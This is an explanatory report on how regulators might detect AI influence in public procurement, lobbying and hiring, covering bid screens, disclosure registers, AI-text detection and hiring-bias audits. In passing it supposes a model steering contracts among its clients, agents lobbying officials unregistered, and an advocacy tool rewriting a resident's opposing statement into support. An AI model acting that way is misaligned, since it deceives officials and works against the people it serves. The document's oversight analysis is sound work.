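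Suppose five caterers have costs of 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98 for the same contract. One AI model advises each of them separately and recommends a 10% markup every time. The bids are then 99, 101.2, 103.4, 105.6 and 107.8. Their coefficient of variation is 3.4%, the same as in the average Swiss cartel, although the caterers have not agreed on anything. If they had chosen their own markups of 4%, 18%, 8%, 20% and 12%, the coefficient would have been 7.9%, close to the average for honest tenders.

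The gap screen gives a different result. The shared-model bids are evenly spaced, so the ratio is 1, as in an honest tender. The bidders had not chosen a winner, so they had not kept the losing bids well above the winner's price.

A simplified formula that Huber and Imhof fitted to their data combines the two screens. It estimates the probability of collusion as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.74 + 0.89*G* − 0.61*V*))),

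where *G* is the gap ratio and *V* is the coefficient of variation in per cent. The result is 90% for the bids of 100 to 106, 15% for the caterers who chose their own markups and 64% for those who shared a model. The last group would therefore be flagged at a threshold of 50% but not at 70%. These probabilities assume that half of all tenders are rigged. If the true share is one in 20, they fall to about 30% for the bids of 100 to 106 and 8% for the shared model.

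| Screen | Cartel | Bidders that only share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of bids | Small | Small, if the model recommends similar markups |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | Large | Ordinary |
| Rotation of winners | Members take turns | No turns, except when busy companies bid high |
| Near-winners and near-losers | Near-winners have had less work, or hold the existing contract | No difference |

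A regulator could therefore use the spread screen to look for shared advice and the other three to rule out a cartel. The example probably exaggerates how similar the bids would be, since the link between agents on the same model was weak in Xu and colleagues' simulated auctions. The table also assumes that the model advises each company separately. A model with access to every client's order book might learn to steer contracts among those clients, and the rotation and near-winner tests could then detect this.

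Investigators look for identical mistakes in rival bids, or for documents with the same author, because cartel members sometimes prepare each other's paperwork. AI makes this evidence less reliable, because two honest companies that use the same model may submit bids with similar wording and the same error.

### Red flags in how an authority buys

An authority can favour a supplier without help from the other bidders. Auditors look for signs of this in contract records. The website opentender.eu collects these records from many European governments and converts them to a common format. The records usually include the buyer, the winner, a product code, the value, the dates and the number of bids.

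| Red flag | How to calculate it | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only one bid | Count the bids for each contract | Few companies can do the work |
| Short deadline | Count the days from the notice to the closing date | The need is urgent |
| Specification that fits one supplier | Compare the requirements with the products on sale | Only one product meets a real need |
| Repeated awards | Calculate each supplier's share of the authority's spending | The supplier is good value |
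| Value just below a tender threshold | Compare the number of contracts just below and just above it | Officials want to avoid a slow procedure |

A computer can calculate most of these from the standard fields. A tailored specification is harder to find because someone who knows the market has to read it. If the county's model wrote a requirement for temperature records in a format that only one manufacturer's sensors produce, the only sign in the contract data might be a single bid.

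Any one red flag is weak evidence on its own. Fazekas and colleagues point out that a single bid can result from corruption or from a cartel whose other members stayed away. A large number of bids can also indicate risk. Their model gave high risk scores to companies whose tenders attracted very few bids or very many, and some cartels submit extra losing bids to make a tender look competitive. AI may make the number of bids even less informative, because it makes bids cheaper to write and so could reduce the number of single-bid contracts even where the specification favours one supplier.

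Researchers combine the flags into an index for this reason. Mihály Fazekas and Gábor Kocsis published one in 2020 that covered 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries. Its national averages agreed with established measures of corruption, and tests on individual contracts also supported it. These checks are weaker validation than proven cases of corruption would be, since many of the established measures depend on people's opinions.

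The meaning of a red flag can depend on which contracts are compared. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examined Colombian contracts that officials had apparently priced to fall just below the threshold for an open tender. These contracts attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for contracts just above the threshold, and their discounts on the estimated price were smaller (4.6% compared with 8.7%). But they had only 0.2 fewer bidders than other contracts of the same value, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simpler procedure used below the threshold therefore seems to explain most of the difference in bidders. An auditor who suspected a county's AI tool of undervaluing contracts would need both comparisons.

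### When a supplier's share rises after an AI tool arrives

Suppose a county awards 40 kitchen-equipment contracts a year, and one supplier usually wins 8 of them. The county starts using an AI tool to score offers, and the next year the supplier wins 14. If the supplier's chance of winning each contract were still 20%, it would win 14 or more about 2% of the time. That is unusual for one county, but about one in 50 such counties would see it by chance.

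The auditor can then look at similar counties that did not adopt the tool. If the supplier's share rose there from 20% to 28%, the whole market was moving towards that supplier, which leaves only 7 of the 15 percentage points to explain. The tool might be biased, or it might have recognised a good supplier that the county's staff had overlooked.

Several records can help to separate the two:

- **Price and performance.** Better buying should lead to lower prices, fewer late deliveries or fewer complaints.
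- **Where the extra wins came from.** It is more suspicious if the supplier gained mainly in tenders where a rival was cheaper and the tool's marks for quality decided the result.
- **A second opinion.** Experienced buyers can score a sample of the offers again without seeing the suppliers' names or the tool's marks. Swap tests of the tool itself are a further check.

These comparisons work less well if the tool also writes the specification. The supplier may have made the best offer under a specification that kept its rivals out, so new judges would choose it too. The auditor would have to compare specifications from before and after the tool was introduced, and ask companies that stopped bidding why they stopped.

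A tool can also favour some bidders for reasons unrelated to what they sell. Walter Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 that language models favour text written by language models over text written by people. If that bias carries over to tenders, a caterer that writes its own bid could score lower than one that uses AI, even if their meals are identical.

### When AI buyers all want the same supplier

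Even good recommendations can cause problems when many buyers receive them at once. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 companies each had to send one load a day for 30 days. A language model acted for each company and ranked three of the 20 carriers, using their prices, customer ratings, size and specialities. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room. Each carrier had a daily limit and raised its price when demand exceeded it.

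With GPT-5.4 mini as the buyer, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on day one. The top carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The choices were sensible. In one set of carriers that the researchers examined closely, the favourite was the cheapest of the established, highly reliable ones. Models from Anthropic and Google also chose this carrier first most often. A test of residual correlation might miss this agreement, because public facts about price and quality explain it.

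The concentration then partly reversed. The favourite could not carry everyone's goods, so many loads went to second and third choices. The favourite's price rose to the maximum within 13 days in one run, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. New carriers with no ratings got work and built up a record. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42%, still above the 18% that random choice would have given them.

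This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved the benefit that shippers got from the market. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated the simulation with prices that adjusted more slowly, the favourite took longer to lose its position but ended up with much the same share. This suggests that the loads spread out mostly because of the capacity limits, and that prices mainly affected how quickly this happened.

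The researchers also tried changing what the buyers could see:

| Change | Effect on the top three carriers' share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Show how much room each carrier has left that day | Fell from 46% to 29% |
| Divide the buyers among three developers' models | No clear effect |
| Keep the carriers in a fixed order on the list | No clear effect |
| Show how popular each carrier is | No clear effect |
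| Replace customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability | No clear effect |

Showing spare capacity also more than doubled the shippers' benefit, from 0.19 to 0.41, because far fewer loads went undelivered. With GPT, the top three carriers' share stayed at or below 31% when each buyer's list had up to ten carriers, but rose to 43% when it had 20. With Claude, the share stayed between 25% and 31% at every list length. The choice of model can therefore still affect a market, even if mixing models has little effect.

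The first-day result is probably close to a worst case, because all 50 buyers had the same instructions apart from a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability. Real companies would set up their systems differently from one another. But the carriers did not try to attract the models' attention, and doing so could have increased the concentration. Reliability had no effect on whether goods arrived, so the simulation cannot show whether better ratings would help where poor suppliers fail to deliver.

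Mistakes in public contracts would take longer to correct than those in this market did. A freight company can quickly switch carriers, but a school-meals contract may fix the supplier and the price for years. If forty counties used tools that all favoured the same caterer, they might discover that it was overstretched only after they had signed. They could reduce that risk by asking each bidder how many more meals it could supply and entering the answer into the tool.

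### Albania's AI minister and the rules on disclosure

Albania has announced the largest role for AI in awarding contracts. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI assistant, minister for public procurement. Diella was to assess every bid independently, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama promised Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation.

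The system he described did not yet exist. In a later speech, published by the Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would oversee technical specifications, budget limits and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions. It would draw on more than 40 public registers so that companies no longer had to collect certificates. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister also described AI in procurement as a goal for the following year.

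Rama also defended Albania's record by citing one red flag, the share of contracts with a single bid. He said it was 23% in Albania in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. But a national average can hide serious problems in one agency. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, including the director of the agency that built Diella, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

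Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency behind Diella, Albania's AI minister, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders. By August 2026 prosecutors had indicted none of the accused, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the tenders under investigation. Although an AI system cannot take a bribe, people who can be bribed still choose its instructions, its data and the suppliers it considers.

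The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews reported that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Rama says Albania has brought its procurement law into line with EU directives. The main directive, from 2014, does not mention AI, but it requires authorities to document their larger tenders, keep those documents for at least three years after the award and tell losing bidders on request why they lost. The EU's AI Act does not list tools for awarding public contracts as high-risk, and the same is true of algorithmic trading, so the Act's rule on keeping logs would not normally apply to these tools.

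An authority could therefore meet its duties by keeping the final scores and a written justification, without recording that a model had produced them. An auditor would need much the same records as for a trading agent, plus the drafts of the specification and the tool's original scores. If the tool recommends suppliers, the file should include the full list of suppliers it received, since a company missing from that list had no chance of being chosen.

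## Tracing AI involvement in lobbying

A company that wants public contracts can try to change the rules that every bidder must meet, as Calder did when it paid a lobbyist to argue for stricter recording of storage temperatures. A lobbying register would show the payment, and the wording of the lobbyist's letters might show that AI helped to write them. It is much harder to find out who decided what the lobbyist should ask for.

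### What the registers record

The main US lobbying law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act. According to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is an individual who is paid by a client, contacts officials more than once, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

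Every quarter, registered lobbyists report the money involved, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. The reports are useful for tracking spending. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, for example, describes a single-quarter spike in major AI companies' own lobbying spending. But lobbyists do not have to name the officials they spoke to, attach their letters, or say whether they supported or opposed a bill.

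The act also leaves some lobbying unreported. It covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive branch officials, so a lobbyist who talks only to the career civil servants drafting a food-safety rule has no contact to report. It exempts comments that respond to an official request for public views. Paid campaigns that urge the public to write in are also excluded, because in 2007 the Senate removed a provision that would have covered them.

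The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and the EU Transparency Register use different tests.

| Register | Who has to register | Minimum | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Lobbying firms, and organisations that employ lobbyists | $3,500 or $16,000 a quarter, and 20% of a lobbyist's time | Positions, letters, names of officials |
| FARA | People and companies doing political work in the US at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal | None | Domestic clients, and many foreign companies whose lobbyists register under the other act |
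| EU Transparency Register | Organisations and self-employed people who seek to influence EU policy | None | Exact sums, which registrants give in bands |

FARA requires agents to file copies of material they distribute, so its register preserves some of the text that the other US register lacks. The EU register covers public campaigns and position papers as well as meetings. Lobbyists must register there to get privileges such as meeting a commissioner, but anybody can email an official without registering.

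### Three ways to use AI, and the record each leaves

In the simplest case, a lobbyist uses software to draft letters. The lobbyist is still registered, and the client's name and fee still appear, but the form has no field for the software. AI can also take a company off the register. An employee who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on lobbying is above the 20% threshold for counting as a lobbyist. If a model takes over the research and drafting and her lobbying time falls to six hours, or 15%, she no longer counts as one, even if she contacts as many officials as before.

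In the second case, an AI agent emails officials itself. The emails count as lobbying contacts because the definition includes any electronic communication on a client's behalf. But a lobbyist must be an individual, and a company that employs no lobbyist has nothing to register. A prosecutor could argue that the employee who set up the agent made the contacts, though supervising it for an hour a month would take far less than 20% of that person's time. FARA and the EU register apply to companies as well as people, so they would more easily cover a company using such an agent, if its lobbying fell within their scope.

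In the third case, Calder's, many companies ask for the same rule because one model advised them to. If all 41 did their own lobbying and each spent $15,000 a quarter, they would spend a total of $615,000 a quarter without any of them registering. If they all registered, the public would see that 41 companies had an interest in food storage, but not that one model had advised them all.

The act requires lobbyists to name any affiliated organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and actively takes part in planning it, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*. The Clerk's examples of taking part include setting priorities among issues and designing strategy, which is much of what Calder's model does. But the model's developer receives money from its clients and contributes none towards the lobbying, so this rule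 doesn't require lobbyists to name it. The rule would cover a sensor maker that paid $6,000 in a quarter and helped plan the campaign, but not one that only paid its trade association dues.

| Case | What the US register would contain | What it would omit |
|---|---|---|
| Software drafts a lobbyist's letters | The client, the lobbyist and the fee | The software, and the letters |
| An agent emails officials itself | Probably nothing | The whole campaign |
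| 41 companies follow one model's advice | Up to 41 separate registrations | The shared adviser |

The House and Senate are redesigning the filing system (Clerk of the House, *Assignment of Unique Identifiers for Reports Filed by Registered Lobbyists*, 2025). Permanent identifiers will make it easier to track a lobbyist across clients. They would not reveal that clients use the same AI model unless Congress also required clients to report which model they use.

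### Nay's test of a model as a lobbyist

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, raised the concern about AI lobbying early and tested how close AI was to doing a lobbyist's work. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title, subjects and summary of a bill in Congress, and a company's description of its business. The model had to decide whether the bill might affect the company, explain its answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. If it answered yes, it wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor asking for changes.

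| Method | Correct answers on 485 company–bill pairs |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not relevant" | 70.9% |
| text-davinci-002, the previous model | 52.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 75.1% |

The better model got about 20 more pairs right than a rule that required no reading. On the 433 pairs where its confidence was above 90, it was right 79% of the time. This was weak performance, but the models now available are far more capable. Nay's main evidence was the improvement between two consecutive model versions.

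The letters are more revealing than the scores. In a letter for the drug company Alkermes, the model supported a bill to let the government negotiate drug prices and suggested more incentives for companies to take part. Nay noted that the letter did not argue for changes suited to the company. He then told the model to seek higher profits for its client and to present the changes as serving broader aims. In the next letter, the model asked the government to consider research and marketing costs when it negotiated. An official who read only the second letter would not have known that an added instruction had changed the request.

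Like Kulveit and colleagues, Nay feared a slow drift away from what people want that no AI system had planned. He thought a drift in lobbying would be especially harmful because law is one of the best records of human values that AI systems can learn from. He left open how lobbying disclosure should change. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) goes further and expects AI agents to help shape the rules that govern them.

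### AI in campaigns and legislatures

Campaign groups already use AI to produce letters in bulk. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Opponents had sent more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency usually receives fewer than half a dozen comments on an agenda item. The consultant who ran the campaign did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

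Nobody outside the campaign knows what the AI did. CiviClick's tools can write individual letters, but the company did not reply to the reporters. Insiders believed the emails had influenced the board. The board had also faced a threat of legal action from a federal prosecutor, and a meeting drew about 250 people, many of them worried about costs. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate this campaign and another, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the fees, so it is a party to the dispute.

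In Knoxville, Tennessee, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities, in partnership with Flock, texted residents during a dispute over the company's licence-plate cameras and offered them AI help with emailing officials. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reports that one resident noticed she would get a draft only if she supported the cameras. Despite the campaign, the county commission voted to cancel the contract.

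The same group campaigned for a merger between two media companies. In *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, Rachel Antell (2026) recounts that she typed a statement against the merger into the group's website and the AI tool turned it into a letter in favour. A spokesman told her that this should not have happened and that the group had strengthened its safeguards.

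Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) relays a Politico report that congressional staff and outside groups increasingly use chatbots to draft bills. This evidence is second-hand and does not include a count.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them. They then counted the texts it flagged among written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish Parliament. The classifier adds up weights for single words and pairs of words, so a reader can check why it flagged a text.

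| Share of texts flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, judged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, judged as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The flags in the first column are almost certainly false, because few politicians could have used such tools then. If the false-positive rate they provide has stayed the same, at least 13% of recent UK statements and 8.5% of recent Swedish motions contain an AI-written paragraph. Suvanto and colleagues searched for disclosures of AI use and found none. Current guidelines recommend disclosure but do not require it.

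### Matching bills to the text they came from

Lobbyists supplied legislators with ready-made text long before AI. Researchers at the University of Chicago built the Legislative Influence Detector to find it. The program uses a search engine to find documents that might match a state bill. It then compares each one with the bill word by word using the Smith–Waterman algorithm, originally designed to compare genetic and protein sequences. Each matching word adds points, each mismatch or gap subtracts some, and the program keeps the stretch of text with the highest score.

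Suppose each matching word adds 2 points and each mismatch subtracts 1. A manufacturer's model bill requires that "storage temperatures must be recorded every hour". A county copies the sentence but changes "must" to "shall". Six words match and one does not, so the score is 11. If a language model rewrites the sentence as "operators shall keep an hourly log of how cold their stores are", no words match and the score is 0, although the duty is the same.

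A text-matching detector found 14,137 cases in which state bills shared text with model legislation. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, and that more than 2,100 had become law. A match is only a reason to investigate, since states also copy from one another openly and many bills share standard legal phrases. AI can also make copying harder to detect, because a sponsor can now have a bill rewritten for each state in seconds. Investigators can still compare unusual provisions, such as an odd recording interval or a definition that only one product meets.

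### Sorting mass comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry had produced over 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed repeal had submitted about 7.7 million under invented names.

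Clustering helped to expose comments written from templates. A program turns each comment into a list of numbers that reflects its words and meaning, then groups comments with similar numbers. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, used this method in 2017 and found about 1.3 million comments built on one sentence frame with interchangeable phrases. A frame with ten slots and three phrases for each can produce 59,049 different comments, but people who read a few dozen side by side can see the pattern.

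Language models can write many letters without a shared template. A clustering program might still group these letters by argument, but it would put genuine letters that make the same argument in the same group. Agencies then need other evidence, such as bursts of submissions or many comments from one internet address. They can also ask the supposed authors whether they wrote the letters.

The Los Angeles agency tried this. Five people replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. If those five were a random sample, the share of people who had not knowingly written could be from about 15% to 95%. With 400 replies, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Even then, people who had never heard of the campaign might be less likely to answer the agency's email, or more likely to answer it angrily.

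*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies group comments by the issues they raise. An agency would count form letters as a sign of public interest but not as independent technical evidence, and would flag near-duplicates that one organisation had generated with AI. This suits US rulemaking, in which agencies must respond to significant arguments, not tally votes. It would help less with an elected board, whose members may reasonably care how many residents object.

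### Estimating how much of a pile of letters AI wrote

An agency can estimate the AI-written share of 10,000 letters without deciding which letters AI wrote. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat the pile as a mixture:

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*,

where *P* describes how people write, *Q* describes how AI writes, and α is the share that comes from AI.

Here is a version with a single word. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of letters by people and 11% of letters by AI. If it appears in 3% of the new letters, then

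0.01(1 − α) + 0.11α = 0.03,

which gives α = 0.2, so AI wrote about a fifth of them.

The real method uses many adjectives at once. Liang and colleagues took texts from before ChatGPT to estimate *P*, and gave a model the same writing instructions to estimate *Q*. They then chose the α that made the new texts most probable, by maximising

*L*(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + α*Q*(*x*ᵢ)],

where *x*ᵢ is one text, or in their main estimates one sentence. They checked the method on mixtures whose true share they knew.

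Researchers have estimated how much AI contributed to peer reviews, the reports in which they assess each other's papers. AI had written or substantially changed an estimated 10.6% of sentences in the reviews for one 2024 AI conference and 16.9% for another. In the first conference's reviews, the word "meticulous" had become almost 35 times as common. The researchers found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for the Nature family of journals. The same method was later used on texts closer to lobbying. By late 2024, AI had helped to write an estimated 18% of the text in US consumers' financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases.

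The estimate works for a population because chance differences between letters average out. In the one-word example, the margin of error on the 20% would be about 3 percentage points with 10,000 letters, but 33 points with 100. The agency can learn very little from a single letter. If it contains "meticulous", the chance that AI wrote it is 73%, so accusing its author would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. If it doesn't, the chance is still 18%, and 89% of AI letters don't contain the word. Using more words reduces the uncertainty about one letter, but an official who relied on them would still accuse some honest writers.

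Both reference samples also go out of date, because new models write differently and people pick up words from AI. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) tracks how the frequencies of 379 marker words changed between 2022 and 2025, to avoid relying on a sample of AI text. An agency could track word frequencies in its own archive of letters, though these would also change when the subjects of the letters changed.

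*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese official sources. The share of text flagged as AI-written rose from almost nothing in 2021 to an average of 5% in the US sources and 7% in the Chinese ones in 2026. The rise was statistically significant in four of the ten sources. The share reached 13% for China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's AI rules, while Pangram flagged none in releases from the White House science office. Pangram helped fund the study, and independent evidence of its accuracy in Chinese is limited. The paper recommends reporting overall trends instead of making confident claims about single documents.

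### Who chose the position?

All these methods detect AI-written text. The concern in Calder's case is AI-directed lobbying, in which a model chooses what to ask for. People can write the text for such lobbying themselves, or use AI to write text for lobbying that they direct.

| | A person chose the position | AI chose the position |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the text** | Traditional lobbying | Calder's lobbyist writes his own letters for a rule that the model suggested |
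| **AI wrote the text** | A resident asks a chatbot to put her complaint into formal English | An agent picks an issue and emails officials about it |

A text detector would flag the resident and miss Calder. In Knoxville, too, AI wrote the text, but the people running the campaign had decided which side it would support.

The best sign of AI direction may be a position that departs from the client's known interests. The first Alkermes letter is an example, since drug companies do not usually volunteer for price negotiations. Investigators can compare a company's request with its annual reports, its earlier lobbying and the positions of similar companies. Calder's request for a stricter temperature rule looks odd if it has to buy new equipment. But if Calder already owns the sensors, the rule raises only its rivals' costs, so a human manager might have thought of it.

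Other signs become stronger when they occur together:

- Companies that have never lobbied on an issue take it up soon after they start using the same model.
- Their letters ask for the same unusual detail, although they have no common lobbyist or trade association.
- The main beneficiary is a company that none of them represents.
- Chat logs show that a manager asked what to lobby for, and not just for help in wording a decision already made.

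Suppose 12 of the 41 companies that use the model begin to lobby on temperature records, compared with 3 of 41 similar companies that don't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the groups may differ in other ways. For example, companies that adopt AI early may also be keener on sensors. Separating the effect of the model's advice from such differences requires a causal test.

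Even this simple comparison would be difficult with federal filings, because they omit lobbyists' positions. A company that supported the temperature rule and one that fought it could file identical reports. Colorado and Massachusetts require lobbyists to state whether they support or oppose a bill, which would give investigators a much better starting point.

### The right to petition

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, including when competitors do so together. In a 1961 case, railroads had hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, and the firm had made its material appear to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid this. Forty-one food companies asking for the same rule would also be protected, whether the idea came from a consultant or a chatbot.

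Critics of disclosure can add that AI helps more people take part in lobbying. Nay thought it might make some lobbying affordable for charities and individual citizens. A chatbot may also help someone who writes poorly in English get a fairer hearing. Earlier research found that detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers' work as AI-generated more often. Anonymity also protects people with unpopular views. The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995 and California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors in 2021.

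Supporters of disclosure reply that it lets everyone keep speaking, whereas a ban would silence some people. US courts have often accepted this argument for paid lobbying. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law in 1954 after reading it narrowly, and in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the current rule on naming affiliated organisations. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gives the reply some support. A label may barely weaken a speaker's message, which also means it may do little to protect the audience. It could still help an official work out how many people wrote independently.

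The case for disclosure is strongest for people paid to organise lobbying. A rule could require them to report who funded a campaign, how many people they contacted, whether AI drafted the messages and whether people could get a draft arguing either side. Residents would not have to report anything about their own letters. California's 2019 law on bots is much narrower. It requires disclosure that an online account is automated when the account is used to influence people on political or commercial matters.

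A rule for AI-directed lobbying would have to go further and require clients to disclose whether an AI system first proposed the position. Calder's managers might answer no in good faith, because by the time they signed they regarded the idea as their own. Their chat logs would be better evidence, but could contain legal advice, trade secrets and remarks about named employees. An investigator would need a specific reason to demand the logs, and a statistical flag might not be enough.

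## Measuring AI influence on hiring

Hiring determines who applies the rules that lobbying changes. Suppose Calder needs a new purchasing manager. Its AI model ranks 100 applicants, and most of those near the top have trained on the temperature-sensor maker's equipment. Whoever gets the job will choose suppliers for years, with or without the model's advice. If the forty other food companies use the same model to fill their vacancies, and the county uses it to shortlist food inspectors, that model's preferences could affect who works throughout the industry and at the agency that inspects it.

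Regulators and researchers already test hiring for bias, but they developed their tests mainly to find discrimination by race, sex and similar characteristics.

### The four-fifths rule and matched CVs

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil-rights laws, uses a screen called the four-fifths rule. It compares the share of each group's applicants who advance with the share for the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of harm to the less successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and a tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, so the tool passes, but it would fail if it advanced one fewer woman.

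The commission treats the 0.8 threshold as a rule of thumb, partly because it ignores the number of applicants. If a tool gave all 200 applicants the same 50% chance, luck alone would push the ratio below 0.8 more than one time in ten. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, success rates of 50% and 41% would pass, although chance could hardly explain the gap.

In a matched-CV audit, researchers send employers invented applications that differ in one detail and count the replies. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than similar CVs with Black-sounding names. Veldanda and colleagues repeated the experiment on AI systems in 2023, as Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) note in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. Veldanda's team varied political affiliation as well as race and sex. The political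 comparison comes closest to a test for influence, because a tool that preferred one party's supporters could change who staffs an agency.

An investigator could adapt the method to Calder by varying whether an applicant had trained on the maker's sensors. But because callbacks are rare, the investigator would have to send about 1,800 CVs of each kind to detect a rise in the callback rate from 7% to 10% with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If these were split among 41 companies, each would receive about 88 invented applications, which a small caterer would surely notice. Swap tests on the model itself avoid this problem.

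### What New York City's audits found

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring and promotion tools independently audited for bias each year and to publish a summary. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor must calculate success rates and ratios by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool that breaks the four-fifths rule can still comply.

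Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if they rely only on the tool's output, give that output more weight than anything else, or use it to overrule human judgement. Calder's managers read each recommendation before they sign, so Calder could conclude that the law does not cover it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, though nearly all of them use software to track applicants. A missing audit may mean that an employer broke the law or that the law never covered it. The title of *Null Compliance* (2024), an early review of the law, refers to this ambiguity.

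By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits. In 53% of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. The true figures could be worse, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. For example, if a tool advances 45 of 100 applicants from one group, and the most successful group's rate is 50%, the first group's ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group, its ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27, depending on how many of the 50 advanced. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers examined could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.

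Some audits used invented data, including scores from a random-number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, as the law allows, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

The city also missed many potential problems in the audits it checked. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department has agreed to make most of the changes the Comptroller recommended.

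### A preference that the audits would miss

Even perfect enforcement would probably not reveal the preference at Calder. The law asks how one tool treats men, women and racial groups, and a model can treat them all equally while favouring applicants with a connection to one company. Here is an invented shortlist for the purchasing job:

| Applicants | Applied | Shortlisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
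| Men | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Trained on the maker's sensors | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Not trained on them | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

The ratio is 1.0 by sex but 0.25 by training. An auditor could run the same calculation across all 41 companies. Vendors that pool their clients' data for the New York audits may already have the data needed.

Deciding which trait to test is harder, because CVs contain hundreds of schools, employers and certificates. Testing 200 irrelevant traits with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about ten flags by chance. The auditor could search for traits in 20 of the companies and then check any flags in the other 21. A confirmed preference might still be reasonable, because people who have trained on the sensors may know more about food storage. A comparison with similar companies that use other models, or none, would help the auditor judge whether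 it is.

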